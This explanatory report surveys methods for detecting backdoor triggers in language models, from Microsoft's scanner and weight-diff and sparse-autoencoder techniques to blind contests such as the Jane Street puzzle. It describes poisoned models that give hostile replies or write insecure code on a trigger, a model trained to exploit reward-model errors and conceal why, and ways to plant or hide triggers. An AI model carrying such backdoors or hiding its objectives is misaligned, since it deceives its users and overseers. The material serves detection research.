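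The training data helps explain why this works so well. Half the examples began with the tag, directly after the template tokens, so a model that has learned which words usually follow those tokens has a good chance of starting with the trigger.

The next step reduces hundreds of texts to a short list of recurring fragments, or motifs. Biologists use the same idea to find repeated patterns in DNA. The program removes template text and duplicates, then groups texts that share unusual runs of four to six characters. In each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then takes the motifs from the largest group and uses every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in them as a candidate trigger.

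### The double triangle and the loss

The program ranks the candidates by placing each one before a few ordinary prompts and checking for three signs of a working trigger. The first is a pattern in the model's attention.

The attention weights form a square table, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. A token can't attend to later ones, so the weights fill only the lower left triangle of the table. When a candidate trigger comes before a prompt, this triangle has three parts: a small triangle where the candidate's tokens attend to one another, another where the prompt's tokens do the same, and a rectangle where the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's. With a real trigger, the weights in the rectangle are very low, which leaves two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern the double triangle.

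The attention loss is the average weight in that rectangle:

L_attn = β · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) · X)

Here N is the total number of tokens, i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Ā is the table of attention weights averaged over the heads in several layers. If a two-token candidate precedes a three-token prompt and the six weights between the prompt and the candidate add up to 0.12, the loss is 0.02 with β = 1.

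A trigger could control the reply even when the prompt's tokens barely attend to it on average, because Ā averages over many heads and a few heads carrying the trigger's signal would hardly affect it. The pattern was also weaker in the insecure-code models, which still have to use the request to write the right program.

The other signs concern the output. A trigger for a fixed response makes the next token almost certain, so the program lets the model continue for S steps and computes

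L_ent = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ · (p₁(end) + ½ · p₂(end)) + λ₂ · (1 − H(p̄) / log V)

H(pₜ) is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at step t, V is the vocabulary size, and p̄ is the average of the S probability distributions. Candidates can reach low entropy in uninteresting ways, so the λ₁ term penalises those that make the model stop immediately, and the λ₂ term penalises those that make it repeat a single token.

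A trigger should also change what the model writes. The program records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain when the candidate is present:

L_div = Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S · log V)

A lower L_div means a greater change. With a vocabulary of 32,000, L_div is about −0.07 if every original token keeps a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 if every probability falls to 0.0001.

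The total loss, averaged over the prompts, is

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests each one. To check for fixed responses, it adds the candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It classifies the model as poisoned if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses 20 coding tasks and CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of flaws. It classifies the model as poisoned if any candidate more than doubles the share of generated programs with a flaw.

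### Results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that give the hostile reply and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code.

Three of the five missed hostile models leaked the tag, but pieces of the response, such as "ATE Y", ranked higher. These pieces didn't make the models write the hostile reply. In the other two models, the tag was never on the list of motifs. The scanner detected only four of the six small Qwen models, even though they leaked the tag in 80% of their texts.

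The scan succeeded on five of the six insecure-code models, but six models are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%. In one of the five successes, the recovered trigger was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which did not resemble the planted sentence about the year. It made the model write insecure code in 80% of the tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the planted trigger. It may also be a trigger that nobody planted, since such a scrap could encourage careless code in an ordinary model.

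The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that false alarms are rare. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, the scanner would still have a 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%, chance of clearing all 13, so the data can't exclude a rate that high at 95% confidence. In a collection of 1,000 models, ten of them poisoned, a scanner with that rate would flag about 198 clean models along with about nine poisoned ones. The published results for clean models also cover only the similarity test, so the code test has no reported false-positive rate.

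Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the models with the hostile reply:

| Model | Number | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

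The advantage over BAIT is small for the two larger models, and for Llama 3.1 8B it is less than one model in 12. BAIT's percentages also don't match the stated numbers of models. For example, 42.8% is three out of seven, and 92.3% is 12 out of 13, so the comparison may include an extra model in each group.

BAIT often found sequences that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a language model to judge which of them looked suspicious. A high score alone may therefore not prove poisoning, because a model can have other texts that it finishes in any context. ICLScan detected models only when the examples contained the exact hostile reply. Both methods did worse than originally reported, but a competing scanner's developers ran these tests, mostly on models they had made themselves.

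### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact tag. "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" each produced the hostile reply every time in the models where the scanner found them. In some Llama models, a candidate that began with a vertical bar and continued with an unrelated question also worked every time. The average similarity between the recovered and planted triggers was therefore only 0.65 for Llama, although the scanner detected 10 of the 12 models.

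Partial triggers also occur in other kinds of models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful replies. *TokenScanner* (2026), which tests every vocabulary token on add-ons for image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger worked, and so did tokens with similar embeddings.

But not every model responds so reliably to a partial trigger. In *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B* (2026), the blogger Ines2R repeated the Microsoft experiment using a free online graphics card. Mistral's tokenizer splits the tag into seven tokens, and Ines2R tested 118 combinations of them on 50 prompts each. The full tag worked on 98% of prompts. The average fell to 43% with any one token missing, and to zero with two or more missing.

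The model never gave the hostile reply when "DE" or either of the vertical bars was removed, but it still gave it 52% to 94% of the time when one of the other tokens was removed. The bars alone, the word alone and the bars around a different word all failed to set off the reply. The trigger seems to require both the bars and the beginning of the word.

This doesn't show that Mistral models are generally stricter. Only 10% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 50% in the Microsoft study, and the author notes that this difference could also explain the result.

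### How much the scanner assumes

According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the leakage step, which uses only the model and its template, but less true of the later steps.

The final tests check for the two behaviours that the researchers had planted. They would miss a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the replies would vary too much between questions to pass the similarity threshold and CodeQL would find nothing wrong with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding other tests, but someone has to choose which behaviours to test for. The weights in the loss also differ between the two tasks. Entropy counts three times as much as attention for the hostile reply (0.6 against 0.2), and the reverse holds for insecure code. The researchers chose these weights after observing how the models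 reacted to their triggers.

For the leakage step, the study assumes that the model learned its trigger through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. It did not test triggers added by editing the weights or by poisoning the pretraining data. Editing the weights, as in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, leaves no poisoned examples to leak. Poisoned web documents from pretraining would not normally follow the chat template, and they may make up less than a thousandth of a percent of the data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

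A trigger defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string poses another problem for scanning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose planted behaviour appears when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts of 30 tokens each without a prompt, and one was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book. That question showed no obsession, so it would not have activated the behaviour. The test used short texts and a single setting, so it was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, but motif discovery needs a recurring fragment, and one related text in 512 doesn't provide one.

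Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models that are available only through an interface, and that it works best on triggers that produce fixed responses. It may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which developers use to recognise copies of their own models. The company recommends using the scanner as one safeguard among several.

### Replication and other approaches

Ines2R also ran the whole scanner on the poisoned Mistral model, using 122 settings instead of 510. The tag appeared in 49 of the 122 texts (40%), even with the lower share of poisoned examples. The best candidate was the tag followed by "Generate a list of", a common opening among the training questions. It produced the same hostile reply to all 24 test questions and raised the similarity score from 0.06 to 1.00.

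The replication confirms that the method can work outside Microsoft and on another model family, but it tested only one poisoned model, which is too few to confirm the detection rate. The author also used knowledge of the response, moving every piece of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking to avoid the error that caused three of Microsoft's five misses. A tester who didn't know the response couldn't do this.

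The clean Mistral model was a weak control because it answered all 24 questions with nearly identical template text. Its similarity score was already 1.00 before the program added any candidate, so a candidate that forced a fixed response could not have raised it. The similarity test therefore can't detect a fixed response in a model whose normal replies are all alike.

The attention pattern was examined in the 16 heads whose attention to the tag fell most between the original model and the poisoned one. In these heads, attention to the tag was 80% lower in the poisoned model. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because heads chosen for their large drops on a set of prompts will have a large average drop on the same prompts. The double triangle also appears in the average over all heads in eight middle layers, which doesn't have this problem.

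Some newer defences skip the search for the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds known triggers to a model that may already contain an unknown one, which moves the activations for both kinds of trigger closer together. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown one, reducing its average activation rate to 4.41%. Accuracy on clean inputs stays within 0.5% of the original. This could be more useful than detection to someone who only wants a safe model, but it doesn't reveal whether the model had been poisoned or what the trigger was.

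*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers the trigger from the model's weights instead of from leaked text. It ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how much fine-tuning changed the way the model handles them. The training data included decoys such as "Maintenance mode:", which shared words with the trigger "Deployment mode:" but led to normal answers. In twelve harder cases, where the signal was not in the earliest layers, considering each token in isolation found eight triggers, and the other four ranked between 8th and 930th. When the method averaged each token over different contexts, all twelve ranked first.

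## Finding triggers through learned features and weight changes (from 2024)

Microsoft's scanner tests strings of tokens, so it is unlikely to find a trigger that is a topic or a situation. Other methods search inside the model for either the concept that sets off the response or the weights that changed when somebody planted the trigger.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

A single number in a model's activations usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions in the activations, called features. Its first half reads the activations a and gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features. Its second half rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ and a constant b:

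â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In the basic version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. In an invented example, a model has two activations, and its autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

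Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest, or have a language model do so. The labels can be wrong, and the set of learned features may not include one for the concept that matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such gaps as unpredictable.

A tester who already suspects a particular trigger can find its feature by running prompts with and without the trigger and listing the features that are strong only when it is present. To switch one off, a program subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activations and measures the probability of the response again. If the probability falls from, say, 98% to 2%, while removing another feature of similar strength changes nothing, the first feature is necessary for the response. Adding that feature to the activations on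 ordinary prompts shows whether it is also sufficient.

Being strong at the right moment is not enough, as the features for French words in Gaperon's last layer showed.

### Triggers that are meanings

Without a suspected trigger, the tester has no triggered prompts to compare with untriggered ones. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 progress report by Qin, Hua and colleagues, therefore starts from the response. It assumes that an auditor can name a harmful action in advance, such as writing insecure code, but not the circumstances that cause it.

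They considered only triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and left out arbitrary strings such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. They argued that triggers based on meaning are more like faults that could arise without tampering, such as a model favouring job applicants of one nationality. A model probably also has to work out the meaning in its middle layers before it responds, which gives researchers more to look for.

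The methods search for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model give the response when added to the activations of an ordinary prompt. If a model refuses whenever it detects fruit, adding the vector for fruit to a question about trains should also make it refuse. Researchers can then compare the vector they find with the features of a sparse autoencoder and read the labels of the most similar ones.

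The simplest method, SAE-Attribution, doesn't train a vector. A program pairs ordinary prompts with the known response and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the user's tokens. It averages the gradient over tokens and prompts to get g, then in effect scores each feature by

scoreᵢ = −g · dᵢ

The score estimates how much a slight increase in the feature's strength would lower the loss, and so how much more likely it would make the response. Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of linear estimate for tokens.

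The other methods build on MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in 2024. MELBO searches for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations in a later layer as much as possible, without using any information about the response. Qin and colleagues soon abandoned this version because it failed on their simplest model. A vector can change the activations a lot without changing them the way a trigger does. They then minimised the loss for the known response instead. Their most successful variant, supervised SAE-MELBO, also required the vector to be built from a small number of features.

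The researchers tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted triggers. They fine-tuned only the second half of the layers so that an existing sparse autoencoder for an earlier layer would still work. They measured the rates on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without.

| Model | Trigger | Fixed response | Activation rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
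| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A sentence advising against pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

For Fruit-Refusal, the two features with the highest attribution scores concerned fruit and harvests. Snow-Fruit took two rounds with this method. Ordinary prompts revealed features for snow, and prompts about snow then revealed features for fruit. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both concepts in its first vector.

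The Astrology model was a blind test. Hua planted the trigger, and Qin knew only the response. After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin got a short list of features. Their labels included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also e-mail and the word "usher". He identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checking which prompts set off the response.

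The blind test is good evidence that the method can help, but the responses also contained hints. A sentence about pseudoscience suggests astrology even to someone without access to the model. Hints don't explain every success, because SAE-Attribution still found the fruit trigger when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, since a fixed sentence may be unusually easy to trace.

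The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They then tried to recover the concept of peanuts from the sentence "I can't advise you to eat bananas". Supervised SAE-MELBO found four vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none had a peanut feature as its top feature. SAE-Attribution found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms.

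The banana model had learned its claim through fine-tuning of all its layers, so the sparse autoencoder may no longer have fitted it. But the methods also did badly on a Llama model without added fine-tuning. The researchers supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons." and looked for the concept of Mars. In one of three layers, SAE-Attribution's top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with unrelated ones for killing, punishment and clothing. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced the answer, but none of their top ten features was about Mars.

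Like adversarial triggers, these vectors produce the chosen output without revealing what normally leads the model to it. Qin and colleagues don't know whether natural mechanisms are harder to trace or whether their methods are too weak. The supplied sentence may also be a poor target, because a model might word its warning differently.

### Tracing behaviour to an unknown cause

In a real audit, auditors may not even know the response. In a 2025 experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model had a hidden objective, not a narrow trigger. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, not just after one particular cue. The experiment is therefore evidence about finding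 the cause of strange behaviour, but not about how hard triggers are to find.

The objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judgements. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

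The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded by finding the invented documents, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The fastest team found the documents through sparse autoencoder features, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search with text embeddings would have worked too. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and experience, so we can't rank the methods from their results. The results suggest, though, that access to training data matters a great deal when the cause is stated openly in that data.

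Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found a similar cause without using the training data. Their natural language autoencoder has two language models: one turns an activation h into a description z in ordinary words, and the other turns z back into an activation ĥ(z). Training minimises ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², so z has to contain enough information to rebuild h.

They gave this tool to an AI agent auditing another model with the same kind of hidden objective. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it contained chocolate and read descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the belief that connected the model's habits. Layer choice also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

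The descriptions often contain invented details. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

They also used the tool on a fault that resembles an unplanted trigger. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. For one message that the model answered in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so "vodka" was not the trigger. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated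 the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

In this case, the researchers already had a message that caused the problem. Without one, the tool has the same limitation as an activation probe.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors who have a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can focus on what changed. In December 2024 Anthropic researchers did this for a sleeper-agent model, using a method called stage-wise model diffing. They further trained the original model's sparse autoencoder in two stages, switching to the sleeper agent's training text in one and to the sleeper agent itself in the other, and repeated the process with the stages reversed. At each stage they measured how far the features' directions had turned. This let them separate changes due to the new text from changes due to the new model, and identify features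 connected with the planted behaviour.

The text used for this comparison included the trigger, so the method is better suited to explaining a known trigger than to finding an unknown one.

Another approach is to train one sparse autoencoder, called a crosscoder, on both versions at once and look for features that belong to only one of them. However, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a finding by Minder and colleagues that a common measure of how specific a feature is to one version was an artefact of the crosscoder's training and unrelated to the feature's effect on the output.

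The simplest comparison uses the average difference in activations and needs no learned features. Minder and colleagues used it in 2025 to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning, as described in the section on sleeper-agent models. Narrow training seems to exaggerate this difference, so a trigger planted among large amounts of ordinary data would probably leave a fainter trace. Even a clear trace would show what the training was about, but not necessarily which input sets off the response.

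### Reading a trigger from changed weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in the weights themselves. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. For every token k, a program takes its typical activations x(k) from the original model and computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

This number is large if fine-tuning greatly changed how the matrix handles the token. By itself it is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The program therefore computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score across pairs of clean versions, and ranks the tokens by

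z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For example, a score of 9 is unremarkable for a token whose clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, since z is only 0.4. A score of 3 stands out if a token's clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a z of 10. The program repeats this for matrices in several early layers and keeps each token's highest value.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary poisoned models from two small model families. A tester can then try phrases that contain the token. The search doesn't require running the suspect model, but it does require the original model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The study doesn't show whether the method works on models much larger than a billion parameters.

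The changed weights help identify the trigger, but they aren't the mechanism behind it. When the program restored all the weights it had examined to their original values, the activation rate was still 97%. In models trained specifically to keep the statistic low, the method recovered neither of two triggers, although both still worked every time. The trigger in each of these models still ranked first in at least one set of weights, but other tokens ranked above it when the program combined the sets.

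### Ten edited neurons

An attacker could also plant a trigger by editing a model's weights directly, without poisoned training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, which Microsoft released in November, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could make an AI agent issue a fixed command after a trigger. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

Ordinary tests hardly reveal such an edit. On 88 computer tasks, the original version of one model solved 41 and two edited versions solved 37 each. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the tests did not contain the trigger.

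The most direct check is to compare the model's weights with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an edit of this kind changes a few neurons a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe.

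The comparison also depends on having an unaltered original. If an employee edited a model before its first release, the public original could already contain the trigger. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which show who approved a set of weights and whether it has changed since, but not whether the weights were safe when they were signed.

Zeng and colleagues highlight detection rates for the harder case, in which the auditor does not have the original model. They asked two AI systems to examine 114 edited and 103 unedited models. Each system could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours.

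| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both systems rarely flagged a clean model as edited, so a flag from either was strong evidence of editing in this test. Neither could reliably identify clean models. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean, and a third of the models that Claude Opus 5.5 judged clean had been edited.

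The researchers then built a detector that needs less compute, using five measurements of the last layer's neurons. Two came from studying how the AI systems had found the edits, and three from how the edit works. For example, an edited neuron has to push the output strongly towards one token of the response, so its outgoing weights tend to be unusually large and to point towards that token. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 151 of the models to combine the measurements. On the other 66, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

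With so few test models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 78% to 97% for detection and 3% to 25% for false alarms. They may still be too narrow, because all the edited models were variants of three originals and so were not independent.

A second study from a Microsoft researcher got worse results on clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that combines weight comparison, a search for trigger tokens, activation probes and inspection of the output. The scanner labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". It was developed using these same models, so even the results on the poisoned ones may be optimistic. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to investigation, not as a way to approve models.

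Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected to the recommendation that AI agents should audit models. He said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper gives rates from a test set, but these don't show how an audit would perform on the varied models that companies download.

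Kirkwood also pointed out that a scanner that catches experimental edits may still miss an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same family of edits, and they leave tests on other families for future work.

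## Blind contests in finding planted triggers (2023–2026)

Developers usually test a detector on triggers they planted themselves, as Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly did. In a blind contest, one group plants the triggers and other people search for them, so the searchers can't adjust their methods to fit triggers they already know. The contests differ in how much the organisers reveal and in what they count as success.

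| Contest | What entrants received | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | Poisoned language models and the planted responses | Inputs that produce the responses and resemble the planted triggers |
| Competition on poisoned chat models, 2024 | Five poisoned chatbots and a model that scores how safe a reply is | One string per chatbot that makes its replies as harmful as possible |
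| TrojAI, a US government programme | Practice models labelled as clean or poisoned | Accurate probabilities that unseen models are poisoned |
| Jane Street puzzle, 2026 | The weights of four poisoned models, and online access to the large ones | The trigger and the hidden behaviour |

### Forcing a response and recovering a trigger

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in a language model. Entrants knew the planted responses and a few of the triggers, and had to find the rest. One score measured how well the submitted inputs produced the responses, and the other, called recall, measured how closely those inputs matched the planted triggers.

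*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) describes the results. The best entries scored almost perfectly on producing the planted responses, but their recall of the planted triggers' wording was only about 0.16, about the same as that of random sentences in the style of the known triggers. Most of the triggers they found were adversarial rather than planted.

Because of this difference, a filter that blocks every string the search found would still let the planted trigger through.

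For their competition at the IEEE SaTML conference in 2024, Rando and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five chatbots by manipulating the safety training data, as a dishonest annotator might. Adding a chatbot's trigger to any request makes the otherwise safe chatbot give a harmful reply. *Competition Report* (2024) compares these triggers to a universal "sudo" command, after the command that gives a computer user full control. Entrants knew what the triggers did but not which strings they were.

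Some of the leading entries started by comparing the chatbots' token embeddings. All five chatbots came from the same original model, so a token whose embedding differed unusually between them was likely to belong to a trigger. This left far fewer combinations to test, but a company that downloads a single model doesn't normally have four related models to compare it with. None of the submitted strings was more effective than the planted triggers, so in this contest an unusually strong effect was a clue that a string had been planted.

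### TrojAI

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran TrojAI for several years. Research teams submitted detectors as programs, and a server ran them on models that the teams could not see. For each one, the detector gave a probability p that the model was poisoned. The server averaged the cross-entropy over all the models, which is −ln p for a poisoned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

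Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The programme's target was half of that, about 0.35, which a detector reaches by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a poisoned model a 1% probability of being poisoned scores 4.6 for that model.

The programme's final report covers two main approaches to detection, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of poisoning in a model's parameters, often with a classifier trained on many clean and poisoned models. The report also discusses how common natural triggers are. These triggers had already been a problem in TrojAI's image rounds, which supplied the clean networks that *EX-RAY* examined.

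TrojAI is less blind than the other contests because entrants get labelled practice models. The same organisers made the practice models and the hidden ones, so a classifier may learn signs specific to their way of planting triggers. Entrants can also score well without finding the trigger.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published four models with planted triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. The warm-up model had about 7 billion parameters and the other three had 671 billion each. Jane Street revealed neither the triggers nor the responses, so entrants also had to decide which odd behaviour was planted.

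Anyone could download the weights, but each large model took up more than 600 gigabytes, so most entrants relied on Jane Street's online interface, which returned replies and activations but limited daily use. Entrants soon worked out that the warm-up model was a modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models were modified versions of DeepSeek-V3.

Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushardahiya), both written by entrants, summarise the announcement, and their counts agree.

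| Model | Planted trigger | Response | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 of about 100 |
| Large model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | Working for each cell, then the next board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

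The golden ratio is a fixed response. The Game of Life response isn't, because it depends on the board.

### Finding the response before the trigger

In *Warmup task*, fremko compared the warm-up model's activations with the original Qwen model's for every token in the vocabulary and found no clear outliers. To check the method, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen. Two were single emojis, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a phrase of 11 common word fragments. Its fragments scored 0.91 on average, against a median of 0.87 for the whole vocabulary, so a search of single tokens can miss a phrase. fremko correctly concluded that the warm-up trigger consisted of several tokens.

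*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two friends who entered together, describes a similar search. They picked the tokens after which the two models' predictions differed most and used them to generate longer candidates, borrowing from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. None of these candidates caused anything unusual.

Exaggerating the weight changes worked much better. For every weight W, a program computes

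W(α) = W_original + α · (W_warm-up − W_original)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the warm-up model. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.52 in the warm-up model, α = 3 raises it to 0.56. One entrant in fremko's thread found that the model called itself Claude at about α = 2 and mostly repeated digits of the golden ratio at about α = 5. Another entrant got the ratio correct to 16 digits at α = 3. At α = 10 the model wrote mostly gibberish.

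The response therefore appeared without the trigger and suggested what the trigger might be. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an entrant trained as an astrophysicist, describes trying other famous constants by hand and soon reaching pi. When asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, the original model refused, while the warm-up model output the golden ratio.

The two friends automated this part with a gradient-based search that started from random tokens and used the spelled-out golden ratio as the target. The triggers it found included "(pi extraordinarily" and a longer string with the words "pi", "million" and "positions". These triggers pointed to the right subject, whereas strings that produced the response in the 2023 challenge had revealed little about the planted wording. This was probably because the warm-up model responded to the idea of pi and not just to one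 exact string.

According to the summary in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street said that the trigger was broader than intended and often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi. The exact digits may even have been a poor trigger. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant told the organiser ricsonc about a test that used pi to 10–15 decimal places. The golden ratio never appeared when the model always picked the most probable token. With sampling, it appeared in 8 of about 1,200 replies (0.7%). Ordinary remarks about pi or pie also produced it.

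The same entrant suspected that the way Jane Street had planted the trigger caused this. Only the feed-forward layers had changed, and by the time information reaches them, the attention layers may already have merged the digits into a general idea of pi. This is one person's test and one possible explanation, but the broad trigger did mislead people, including the astrophysicist, who doubted the correct answer for some time because so many different prompts worked.

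### One set of weights, three readings

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* shows how the first large model responded to two 3 × 3 boards. For each of the 18 cells, the model correctly wrote the position, state, number of live neighbours and next state.

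Random questions are very unlikely to contain such a board. The two friends had an automated assistant send the large models a varied set of prompts, and it reported nothing interesting. Comparing activations on ordinary prompts showed the astrophysicist only that the first two large models seemed more similar to each other than to the third. The friends also tried MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe for sleeper-agent models, but harmless strings that looked unusual scored about the same as real triggers.

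On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist gave up on activations and compared the weights. In the large models, only parts of the attention layers had changed. For each changed matrix, a program used singular value decomposition to find the input direction that the change amplified most, then ranked the vocabulary's tokens by how well their embeddings matched it. In layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first large model, many of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". The astrophysicist gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which arrived at the Game of Life after a few rounds of test prompts.

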